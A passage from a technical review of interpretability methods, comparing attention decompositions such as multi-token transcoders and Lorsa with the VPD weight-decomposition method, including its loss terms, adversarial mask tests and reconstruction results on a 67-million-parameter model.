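A softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern. Training minimizes the squared difference between this pattern and the head's real one, plus penalties on feature activity. Each unit is one matched pair of features, so if 100 features are active on each side, there are at most 100 terms to inspect, compared with 10,000 in a QK attribution.

An attention head's score is already a sum of products, one for each dimension of its queries and keys, so a sparse version is useful only if it needs far fewer terms. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to achieve this while keeping the normalized error below about 0.25. In almost every variant, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more features didn't help. When they trained on several heads at once, the remaining features tended to cancel out, half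 raising the attention scores and half lowering them.

The induction features were easy to interpret. For example, some performed induction on surnames, and others on syllables in words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that they couldn't reproduce attention patterns with a reasonable number of one-dimensional features, so they turned to features with several dimensions.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, LessWrong, 2026) keeps one-dimensional features but drops the one-to-one pairing. In each layer of GPT-2, one transcoder learns query features from the residual stream and another learns key features, and together they reconstruct the attention patterns of all the layer's heads. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in later layers. This is well below the 64 dimensions of each head's queries and keys. But any query feature can interact with any key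 feature, so 15 active features on each side produce up to 225 terms. The project uses another type of transcoder for the heads' values and a third for the MLPs, so that learned features replace both the attention layers and the MLPs.

### Multi-token transcoders

The multi-token transcoders that Jermyn and colleagues used to look for attention superposition have features that travel between tokens. An encoder computes a feature's activation $a_f$ at the source token, a mixture of the model's own attention patterns carries it to later tokens, and a decoder vector $d_f$ writes the result there:

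$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} P^f_{ij}\, a_f(x_j), \qquad P^f = c_{f,0}\, I + \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^h$$

The numbers $c_{f,h}$ specify how much feature $f$ uses each head. Suppose $f$ uses two heads with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the heads place 0.9 and 0.5 of their attention on "Sally". The combined weight is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so a feature with an activation of 5 on "Sally" arrives with a strength of 3.7. The identity matrix $I$ lets a feature stay at its own token, as in an MLP.

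The training target is either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the whole layer, including the MLP. The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty on activations and a penalty on negative preactivations, which keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

Many attention patterns were easy to interpret with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks sentiment and changes sign when the text negates a negative statement. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

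Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn features together with how attention heads move them between tokens. For comparison, they trained features as in an ordinary autoencoder and separately learned how single heads move them. These features were harder to interpret, and at most levels of sparsity they reconstructed the layer no better, or substantially worse, than multi-token transcoders with one head per feature.

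When the researchers grouped features that use the same heads in similar proportions, the group sizes followed a smooth power law. They had thought attention behaviours might come in two sizes, because a skip-trigram has to move only one direction while copying has to move many. If there is no natural size, any method that fixes the number of dimensions per unit will split some behaviours.

Multi-token transcoders also leave the "why" question open, since they take their attention patterns from the model.

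### Low-rank sparse attention

A more ambitious option is to learn new heads. Jermyn and colleagues first tried this with a wide layer of many heads, trained to reproduce the original attention layer's output. To keep each head simple, they considered a penalty of the form

$$\left[\,\|W_{QK}\|_* \; \|W_{OV}\|_*\,\right]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose that β is 0.75 and every direction a head uses adds 1 to the relevant norm. A head with two directions in each circuit has a penalty of $4^{0.75}$, or about 2.83. If it performs two unrelated skip-trigrams, two one-dimensional heads can do the same for a total of 2, so the penalty favours splitting it. If it performs induction, either of two matches may have to move either of two pieces of information. That would take four one-dimensional heads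 and a total penalty of 4, so the penalty favours keeping the head whole.

Some heads in this layer did perform recognizable skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were messy and the researchers couldn't solve the training problems.

He and colleagues, from the OpenMOSS team, got a similar idea to work with simpler constraints. Their low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$. The activation of a Lorsa head at position $i$ is

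$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; w_v^\top x_j$$

where $A$ is an attention pattern that Lorsa computes with its own query and key weights. At each token, only the $K$ heads with the largest activations write to the output, and each adds $z_i\, w_o$. The training loss is simply the squared difference from the original layer's output. He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, using 800 million tokens for each:

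| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

Ideally the queries and keys would be one-dimensional too, but reconstruction became much worse when He and colleagues made them smaller than in the original heads, so they kept the original size. To save parameters, they had 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one set of query and key weights. Each group is almost an ordinary head whose output dimensions can switch on and off separately. He and colleagues acknowledge that the sharing raises doubts about whether researchers can understand each Lorsa head independently.

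Many Lorsa heads nevertheless have clear roles. One in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you" and corresponds about equally to two of the original heads in layer 5. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. In an automated test of how well a language model could describe individual units, Lorsa beat autoencoders of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons, lost in 3 and tied in 15.

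In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a family of Lorsa heads for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them move information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. The transcoder graph for Haiku's addition has a similar mix of approximate sizes and last digits, although both the method and the model are different.

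Other results are less encouraging. Pythia's Lorsa layers have separate heads for induction on "you", "ve" and last names, and for induction in Italian. These may be fragments of one broad behaviour, which would be the attention version of feature splitting. Early attempts by He and colleagues also failed to find Lorsa heads in different layers that work together as induction heads do, with one head's output becoming part of another's key. A circuit for induction has to show such combinations.

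Most Lorsa heads never activate, and neither do most features in autoencoders trained on attention outputs. OpenMOSS's page for its software library, *Llamascopium*, attributes this mainly to the low-rank structure of attention outputs, which occupy only some of the available dimensions. A unit that starts with a random direction may therefore have little to respond to. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) starts Lorsa heads in better directions. For each original attention head, the method takes the values the head computes on sample text, maps them back to the width of the residual stream, subtracts their mean, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they vary most. The Lorsa heads assigned to that head start in those directions.

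### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, which use Lorsa for the attention layers and transcoders for the MLPs. Lin and colleagues present such a graph for the Dallas prompt in Qwen 3 1.7B. Neuronpedia's *15-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64* covers layer 15 of this model and has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active at each token. If all 28 layers use the same settings, about 1,800 Lorsa heads are active per token before pruning. For comparison, the transcoder for Haiku had 235 active features per token across all its layers.

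Using Lorsa heads as nodes simplifies the edges. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's activation $z_i$ depends linearly on earlier features. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and writes a vector $d$, and a Lorsa head with $w_v^\top d = 0.5$ puts 0.9 of its attention on the feature's token. The feature then contributes 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8 to that head's activation. Information can move between tokens only through a Lorsa node or an error node, so computing an edge doesn't require summing over exponentially many paths through chains of heads.

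These graphs can also help explain why a head attends to a particular token, because QK tracing works on Lorsa's query and key weights. However, it explains an attention pattern that Lorsa learned, and He and colleagues report that these patterns aren't just copies of the original ones. Lorsa is trained only to match the layer's output, so a Lorsa head could attend to the right token for a reason that plays no part in the original model. The explanation is therefore a hypothesis that needs to be tested by intervening on the original heads, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Aunt Sally".

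### Errors that build up between layers

Each learned attention layer also adds error nodes, so a path through several such layers loses more of its influence to errors. Kamath and colleagues abandoned both attention-output autoencoders and multi-token transcoders for this reason. Complete replacement models also feed one learned approximation into the next, so they have the same risk.

Larger dictionaries may not solve this. He and colleagues found that Lorsa and autoencoders trained on the same attention layer tend to fail on the same tokens, with errors that point in similar directions. Some of what an attention layer does may therefore be hard to describe with any small set of active directions.

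Error nodes can also account for much of the computation. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits of autoencoder features that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where the full model scores 1. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted part of the circuit depended on a part that nobody had interpreted.

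Draye and colleagues avoid learned attention units by making the model's own attention sparse. Across ten graphs, their version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer connections between tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. The graphs add no error nodes for attention, but they describe a retrained model rather than the original.

Jermyn and colleagues suggested extending multi-token transcoders across layers, which might reduce the number of steps at which errors arise. Anthropic's interpretability team has since focused less on decomposing whole models and more on research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

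### Whether weight decomposition came first

Lorsa is the strongest counterexample to Bushnaq and colleagues' claim that VPD, their method for splitting weight matrices, gives "perhaps for the first time" a satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve several heads. Lorsa had produced interpretable units that span heads a year earlier, in a model more than 100 times as large as the 67-million-parameter one used for VPD.

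The claim therefore depends on what counts as satisfying. Lorsa's one-dimensional units cover only what a head reads and writes. Many units share the part that determines where to attend, which still has 64 or 128 dimensions, and nothing in the training ensures that this part works as the original does. Bushnaq and colleagues split the query and key matrices as well, and their pieces are parts of the model's own weights. They have a good case for being first to do this in a language model, but not to divide attention into interpretable units that span heads.

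They also argue that it has been difficult to use one activation-based approach for both attention layers and MLPs. This fits complete replacement models, which need two kinds of unit, and nuppal's project, which needs three. It applies less to multi-token transcoders, since the version trained on the residual stream after a whole layer uses the same kind of feature for attention and the MLP. Many of that version's features attend only to their own token and behave like MLP features.

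## Splitting weight matrices into components

Attention layers and MLPs both consist of weight matrices, so a method that splits weight matrices can treat both the same way. To choose among the many possible splits, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its weights on any one input. This approach began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but removing them shouldn't change the output on a prompt about something else.

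Part of a matrix can go unused for several reasons. A rank-one piece $uv^\top$ does nothing if the input has no component along $v$. It may also feed a ReLU neuron that stays at zero, or contribute to a query that no key matches. Pieces that the model regularly needs together, but never separately, are good candidates for a single step of its algorithm. This assumes that the model has separable parts, which it wouldn't if it used all its weights equally on every input.

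### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues look for components with four properties, including parameter-faithfulness and minimality. Parameter-faithful components add up to the model's weights, which is a stricter requirement than giving the same outputs. Components are minimal if the model needs as few of them as possible on each input. A neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but it is not minimal because it is unnecessarily long.

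The components should be mechanistically faithful, meaning that the output stays the same when one removes any combination of the unneeded components, to any degree. Finally, each component should be simple. Otherwise one could present the whole network as a single component, as Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, points out in episode 41 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025).

### From APD to VPD

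Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), gives every component a full set of weights, as large as the network itself, so a thousand components take up a thousand times as much memory as the network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes. It keeps the $k$ components with the largest estimates and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output, while a penalty favours low-rank components. APD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks with small errors, but often only after extensive tuning. Researchers have to choose $k$ in advance, and the gradient estimates can be inaccurate.

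*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems. Its method, SPD, splits each matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. SPD learns to predict which subcomponents the network needs on each input, rather than keeping a fixed number. It tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the other subcomponents and checking that the network's output stays nearly the same. SPD worked on toy networks that were too difficult for APD, but nobody used it to decompose a whole language model.

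VPD (adVersarial parameter decomposition), from 2026, keeps SPD's framework. It mainly adds a search for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unneeded subcomponents, and a penalty on subcomponents that are often needed.

### Subcomponents and the remainder

VPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W^l = \sum_{c=1}^{C_l} u_c^l \,(v_c^l)^\top + \Delta^l$$

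Each subcomponent reads the direction $v_c^l$ and writes the direction $u_c^l$. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices inside the four layers of their model, but not the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, including 3,072 for the first matrix of each MLP. That is more than the 768 rank-one pieces that would be enough to reproduce the matrix, since its rank is at most 768.

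The toy network that stores five features in two dimensions shows why extra subcomponents are useful. Its first matrix turns five inputs into two numbers, so two subcomponents could reproduce it, but most inputs would require both. With five subcomponents, one per feature, the network uses only one when a single feature is active, because the other four act on inputs that are zero.

The second matrix turns the two numbers back into five outputs. The five directions overlap, but the ReLU filters out the interference, so removing the subcomponents for inactive features does not change the output. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should also work in larger networks as long as features are nearly at right angles or something later in the network removes the interference.

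Some steps need more than one subcomponent. The explainer gives the example of a hypothetical model that represents the time of day as the hand of a 24-hour clock in two dimensions. To add three hours, the model rotates the hand by 45 degrees. The rotation matrix has rank 2, so the rotation needs two subcomponents. A transcoder would have to approximate the rotation with many features, each covering one time of day.

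The remainder $\Delta^l$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. It makes the sum exact by definition, and since it can have any rank, it could hide a lot of computation. VPD therefore treats it as never needed, so the output should stay the same when one removes any part of it. One term of the training loss also keeps it small:

$$L_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l} \sum_{i,j} \left(\Delta^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

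where $N$ is the number of weights in the decomposed matrices. The remainder can't always shrink to zero. The query and key matrices have 768 rows and columns but got only 512 subcomponents each, so a remainder is unavoidable unless the matrix's rank is 512 or less.

### Causal importance and masks

For every subcomponent at every token, a second network predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the subcomponent can be fully or partly removed at that token without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means it has to stay. The importance need not match how strongly the subcomponent responds to the input, because later steps in the model may cancel its output or leave it unused.

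In SPD, each subcomponent has its own tiny importance network, whose only input is $v^\top x$, the number that the subcomponent reads. VPD uses a single transformer with eight layers for all of them. Its input is everything that enters the 24 matrices at each token, and it can use later tokens as well as earlier ones, because a subcomponent's effect at one token may matter only for later predictions. The published dimensions imply that this transformer has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the 28 million it helps to decompose. A network of that size could perform some of the model's computation itself by picking a convenient set of subcomponents for each input, so its predictions need a strict test.

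The test multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m$ between $g$ and 1:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

An importance of 1 forces the mask to be 1. With an importance of 0.2, the mask can be anything from 0.2 to 1, and $r = 0.5$ gives 0.6. The masks define a new weight matrix at each token $t$:

$$W'^{\,l}_t = \sum_c m^l_{t,c}\; u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^\top + m^l_{t,\Delta}\,\Delta^l$$

The model should give nearly the same output with these matrices as with the original ones, for every allowed choice of masks. This is much more demanding than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose subcomponent A raises a logit by 1 on some input and subcomponent B lowers it by 1. Different masks then change the logit as follows:

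| Mask of A | Mask of B | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

VPD has to count both A and B as important, because only an importance of 1 for both guarantees that the logit doesn't change. They would look unimportant if one always removed them together. But if both had an importance of 0, every row of the table would be an allowed choice of masks, and some rows change the logit. Giving only A an importance of 1 doesn't help, because the masks could then be 1 for A and 0 for B.

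The test is less informative when two subcomponents have the same effect. Suppose A and B each add 1 to a signal, and any amount above 1 makes no difference to later layers. If A has an importance of 1, the signal never falls below 1 whatever happens to B, so B can have an importance of 0 even though the original model uses both. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) warn in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that a decomposition could lose redundant mechanisms this way. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small suggest that language models may contain such redundancy.

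### A lookup table that gives every answer

A decomposition can reproduce every output and still be useless. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine making up one component for each training input, chosen so that the network gives the right output on that input using that component alone. The component has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. A final component, with an importance of 0 on every input, contains the network's weights minus all the made-up components. The components add up to the weights, the network needs only one of them per input, and every output is correct. But they are just a lookup table that one could construct without looking inside the network, and they would not help on a new input.

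The smallest example is a network with a single weight of 3, which multiplies its input by 3. If there are three training inputs, the lookup table has three components of 3 and a leftover component of −6. On the first input, different choices give the following weights:

| Components switched on | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| First only | 3 |
| All four | 3 |
| First and second | 6 |
| First and leftover | −3 |

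The lookup table works if the unimportant components are all off or all on. It fails once they can be on in any combination, because switching on the second component doubles the output and switching on the leftover reverses the output's sign. The sensible decomposition, a single component equal to 3 that is important on every input, passes the test.

Training can even favour such a cheat. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* considers a 2-by-2 matrix that returns its input unchanged. A correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and most inputs need both. A false one has many subcomponents arranged in a circle, and the importance network keeps only the one pointing in the input's direction. This uses one subcomponent instead of two, so it scores better on minimality, but the importance network is doing part of the computation. Masks between $g$ and 1 prevent this by partly switching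 on the other subcomponents, along with any filler added to make the subcomponents sum to the original matrix.

The same requirement is the main reason to expect less feature splitting than in transcoders. Braun and colleagues argued that a transcoder can always add narrower features to make its activations sparser, whereas with extra components the total would no longer equal the original weights. But the lookup table shows that a leftover component can always correct the total. The requirement is therefore not enough to prevent splitting, and much of the prevention has to come from the rule about combinations.

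### Random and worst-case masks

Nobody can try every combination of masks, so VPD samples them in two ways. One is to draw each $r$ at random between 0 and 1 and measure the KL divergence between the original output and the masked one. For a batch of $B$ texts, with $f(x_b \mid W)$ for the model's output on text $x_b$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{stoch}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\Big(f(x_b \mid W)\;\Big\|\; f\big(x_b \mid W'(r)\big)\Big), \qquad r \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

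At each token, training masks a random subset of the 24 matrices, which produces a greater variety of tests than always masking all of them.

With thousands of masks at every token, though, random draws almost never hit the rare combinations that do the most damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition on random masks only, they could still find masks that made the model's predictions worse than guessing. VPD therefore also uses the worst masks it can find:

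$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\Big(f(x_b \mid W)\;\Big\|\; f\big(x_b \mid W'(r)\big)\Big)$$

An optimizer called the adversary searches for this maximum by gradient ascent. It repeatedly changes each $r$ in the direction that increases the divergence, while keeping $r$ between 0 and 1. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes this as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the importance network. If the adversary finds a damaging combination, training can raise the importance of the subcomponents involved or change the subcomponents themselves.

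A full search at every training step would take too much compute. Instead, the adversary takes three steps per batch and keeps its values of $r$ for the next batch, so they gradually become more damaging. But $r$ could get stuck at harmless values, so when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the finished decomposition, they restart the search on each batch and give it more steps.

### When the test is too strict

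Full robustness to an adversary may be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, circuits unused in the current task still add a little noise. Suppose 100 unused subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.1, half of them up and half down, so that their effects cancel. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3. An adversary can keep the 50 that raise it and remove the 50 that lower it, which changes the logit by 5. By this standard, all 100 subcomponents would count as important, although the network isn't using any of them for the task.

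On another input, however, the same subcomponents might shift the logit in other directions. If those directions are random, masks that changed the logit by 5 on the first input typically change it by only about 0.7 on the second. Bushnaq and colleagues use this difference to separate harmless noise from real defects. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary has to use the same values of $r$ for every text in the batch, so it can do serious damage only through a flaw that affects many inputs. In training, each place in the batch has its own values, but these carry over to new texts, so the adversary can't fully adapt them to any one text.

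Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals people would actually want to make. For example, someone might remove subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology and expect the model to behave as before on everything else. A systematic flaw could ruin this plan, but a combination of masks that exploits the noise on one text probably wouldn't, because people are unlikely to choose it by accident and it would do little harm on other texts.

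They also concede that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. That is reasonable for a short description, but whether it is faithful enough depends on the intended use. A decomposition could be robust enough for removing biology knowledge but unreliable for edits that combine subcomponents in more unusual ways. This is a practical concern as well as a theoretical one, because their decomposition withstands only a fairly weak adversary.

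### Combining explanations of single inputs

Robustness matters so much because Bushnaq and colleagues want to build an explanation of the whole model from explanations of single inputs. Suppose the model needs the set of subcomponents $S_1$ on input $x_1$ and the set $S_2$ on input $x_2$. If unimportant subcomponents can be on or off in any combination, the two sets together should work on both inputs:

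$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_2}\theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of subcomponent $i$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model needs 200 subcomponents to close a bracket in one text and 180 to choose a pronoun in another, with 50 in both sets. The combined set has 330. The extra 130 are unimportant for the bracket, so turning them on shouldn't change that prediction. The lookup table fails at this. Its first two components each give the right weight of 3 on their own input, but together they give 6, which is wrong on both.

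In principle, researchers could keep combining explanations, first for all brackets, then for all punctuation, and eventually for the model's whole behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this. The relevant combinations of subcomponents are less extreme than those an unrestricted adversary would find, because the model needs these subcomponents on other inputs. As one improvement, they suggest focusing the adversary's search on these combinations.

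### Keeping subcomponents few and simple

The importance network could pass every test by giving each subcomponent an importance of 1, since no mask could then change anything. A penalty on importance prevents this. Let

$$s_c^l = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left|g^l_{b,t,c}\right|^p$$

be a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each. The penalty is the sum of these totals divided by the number of tokens:

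$$L_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_l\sum_c s_c^l$$

During training, the exponent $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4. At first, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, which makes the optimization easier. By the end it adds about 0.4, so the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

Restricting the subcomponents to rank one keeps them fairly simple, but two unrelated mechanisms can still share one rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to have one role when $v^\top x$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Separating the two roles doesn't lower the importance penalty. If each role is needed at four tokens, with no overlap, one shared subcomponent is important at eight tokens and two separate ones are important at four each, so the total is eight either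 way.

VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the total importance:

$$L_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_l\sum_c s_c^l \,\log_2\!\left(1+s_c^l\right)$$

Before dividing by the number of tokens, the penalty is 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4, for the shared subcomponent and 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6, for the two separate ones, so splitting now lowers the penalty. Splitting a subcomponent with only one role would double the penalty, because both halves would be important at all eight tokens.

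Information theory offers a justification for the logarithm. Rounding errors in a subcomponent's numbers affect more outputs if the model needs that subcomponent more often, so an accurate description has to specify those numbers more precisely. The number of extra bits this takes grows with the logarithm of how often the model needs the subcomponent. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at this penalty largely by trial and error. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and they point out that a short list of weights isn't the same as a short description of what the model computes with them.

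Minimality also works best for mechanisms that the model uses only some of the time. One reader of the paper objected that the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the method can find subcomponents used almost everywhere, such as a pair that makes attention heads attend to the previous token. But they agreed that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token. The importance values would then be the same for every circuit and couldn't be used to tell which subcomponents belong to which circuit.

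### The complete training loss

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimize

$$L_{\text{VPD}} = \beta_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}$$

For the 67-million-parameter model, training took 400,000 steps with these coefficients:

| Term | What it penalizes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
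| $L_{\text{adv}}$ | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| $L_{\text{stoch}}$ | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| $L_{\text{imp}}$ | Needing many subcomponents at a token | 0.0002 |
| $L_{\text{freq}}$ | Needing the same subcomponent at many tokens | 0.0001 |
| $L_{\Delta}$ | A large remainder | 10,000,000 |

The last coefficient is so large because $L_{\Delta}$ is an average of very small squared numbers, and the coefficient's exact value makes little difference. Random masks remain useful alongside the adversary because they keep training from stalling early on and from improving the worst cases at the expense of typical ones.

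The results are much more sensitive to the coefficient of $L_{\text{imp}}$. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once. This coefficient and the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversary usually need tuning for each new model. Unlike APD, VPD doesn't require researchers to guess the number of active components, but their choices still affect how finely it divides the model.

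All of these terms score a subcomponent by its effect on the final output or by the weights themselves. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposes ASPD, which also uses the model's internal activations to choose among the many possible decompositions.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but one step of the model's algorithm may involve several matrices or need a rank higher than one. After training, VPD can therefore group subcomponents into components. A component counts as important at a token if any of its members has an importance above 0.01 there. The best grouping is the one that allows the shortest description of what the model uses, with the cost

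$$L_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of components, $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which component $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the sum of the ranks of its matrices. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to identify which of the $k$ components is in use. The other term is the description length of the component's weights, and the researcher sets its coefficient $\alpha$.

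Suppose there are 1,000 components, so that $\log_2 k$ is about 10, and two of them have rank 1 and are each important at 100 tokens. Kept separate, they cost 200 × (10 + α), or 2,000 + 200α. If they are always important at the same tokens, merging them gives a component of rank 2 that is important at 100 tokens, and the cost falls to 1,000 + 200α. If they are never important together, the merged component is important at 200 tokens and the cost rises to 2,000 + 400α. In between, merging pays if

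$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the share of one component's tokens at which the other is important too. With α = 5, the two merge if they coincide more than about half the time.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time to minimize an objective function. It usually picks one of the few merges that give the lowest value, with some randomness so that an early choice doesn't block a better grouping later. Once everything is in one group, it goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

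Bushnaq and colleagues tuned this procedure only lightly and rarely used it, because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own. It can also miss mechanisms in attention, because it compares the importance of subcomponents only at the same token. In an induction head, the query subcomponent acts at the current token and the key subcomponent at an earlier one, so the two may never be important at the same position even though they form one mechanism.

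Grouping subcomponents only after training may also mean that training enforces a stricter condition than the final components need. If two subcomponents form a single mechanism, like the two that rotate the clock hand, it would be enough to test the effect of removing them together. But the groups don't exist yet during training, so the adversary can remove one without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes problems in practice, and they suggest that future methods could learn the groups during training.

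## How well weight components account for a model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on their 67-million-parameter model, which they had trained themselves on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Of the 38,912 subcomponents that VPD started with, only 9,972 ended up in use, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token the model needs 205 of them:

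| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Writing out 205 subcomponents takes fewer than 800,000 numbers, or about 3% of the 28 million in the decomposed matrices. This is a short description of what the model uses at one token, provided the model does not need the rest.

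### Predictions with the other subcomponents removed

To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed subcomponents in several ways and measured the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The original model's loss is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.7%. All the other rows leave out the remainder, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't cover:

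| Mask on each subcomponent | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between the importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| On if importance is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

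The second row shows that the remainder matters little on average. The next three rows show that the unimportant subcomponents do make a difference. Removing all of them raises the loss from about 2.72 to 2.94 and lowers the typical probability to about 5.3%. Random masks raise the loss less because they leave about half of each unimportant subcomponent in place.

Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so 11.8% means that the masked model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps. It doesn't mean that the decomposition explains only 11.8% of the model, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small increase in loss greatly reduces the compute recovered. Even the increase of 0.01 from leaving out the remainder reduces the compute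 recovered by 18%.

Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues found one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8% to 27% while replacing all the matrices inside a model. But the two models differ greatly in size, and the comparison is fair only if their developers used training compute with similar efficiency.

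Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD's reconstruction with the masks from the fourth and sixth rows becomes almost perfect when those masks are added to the training loss. They left the masks out because the importance network can lower the loss on them without improving the decomposition. The losses of 2.94 and 2.99 are therefore more informative than the lower losses from training on these masks would have been.

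### Predictions under the worst masks

The adversarial test is much harder, and the damage grows with the number of steps that the adversary takes in its search for the worst masks:

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

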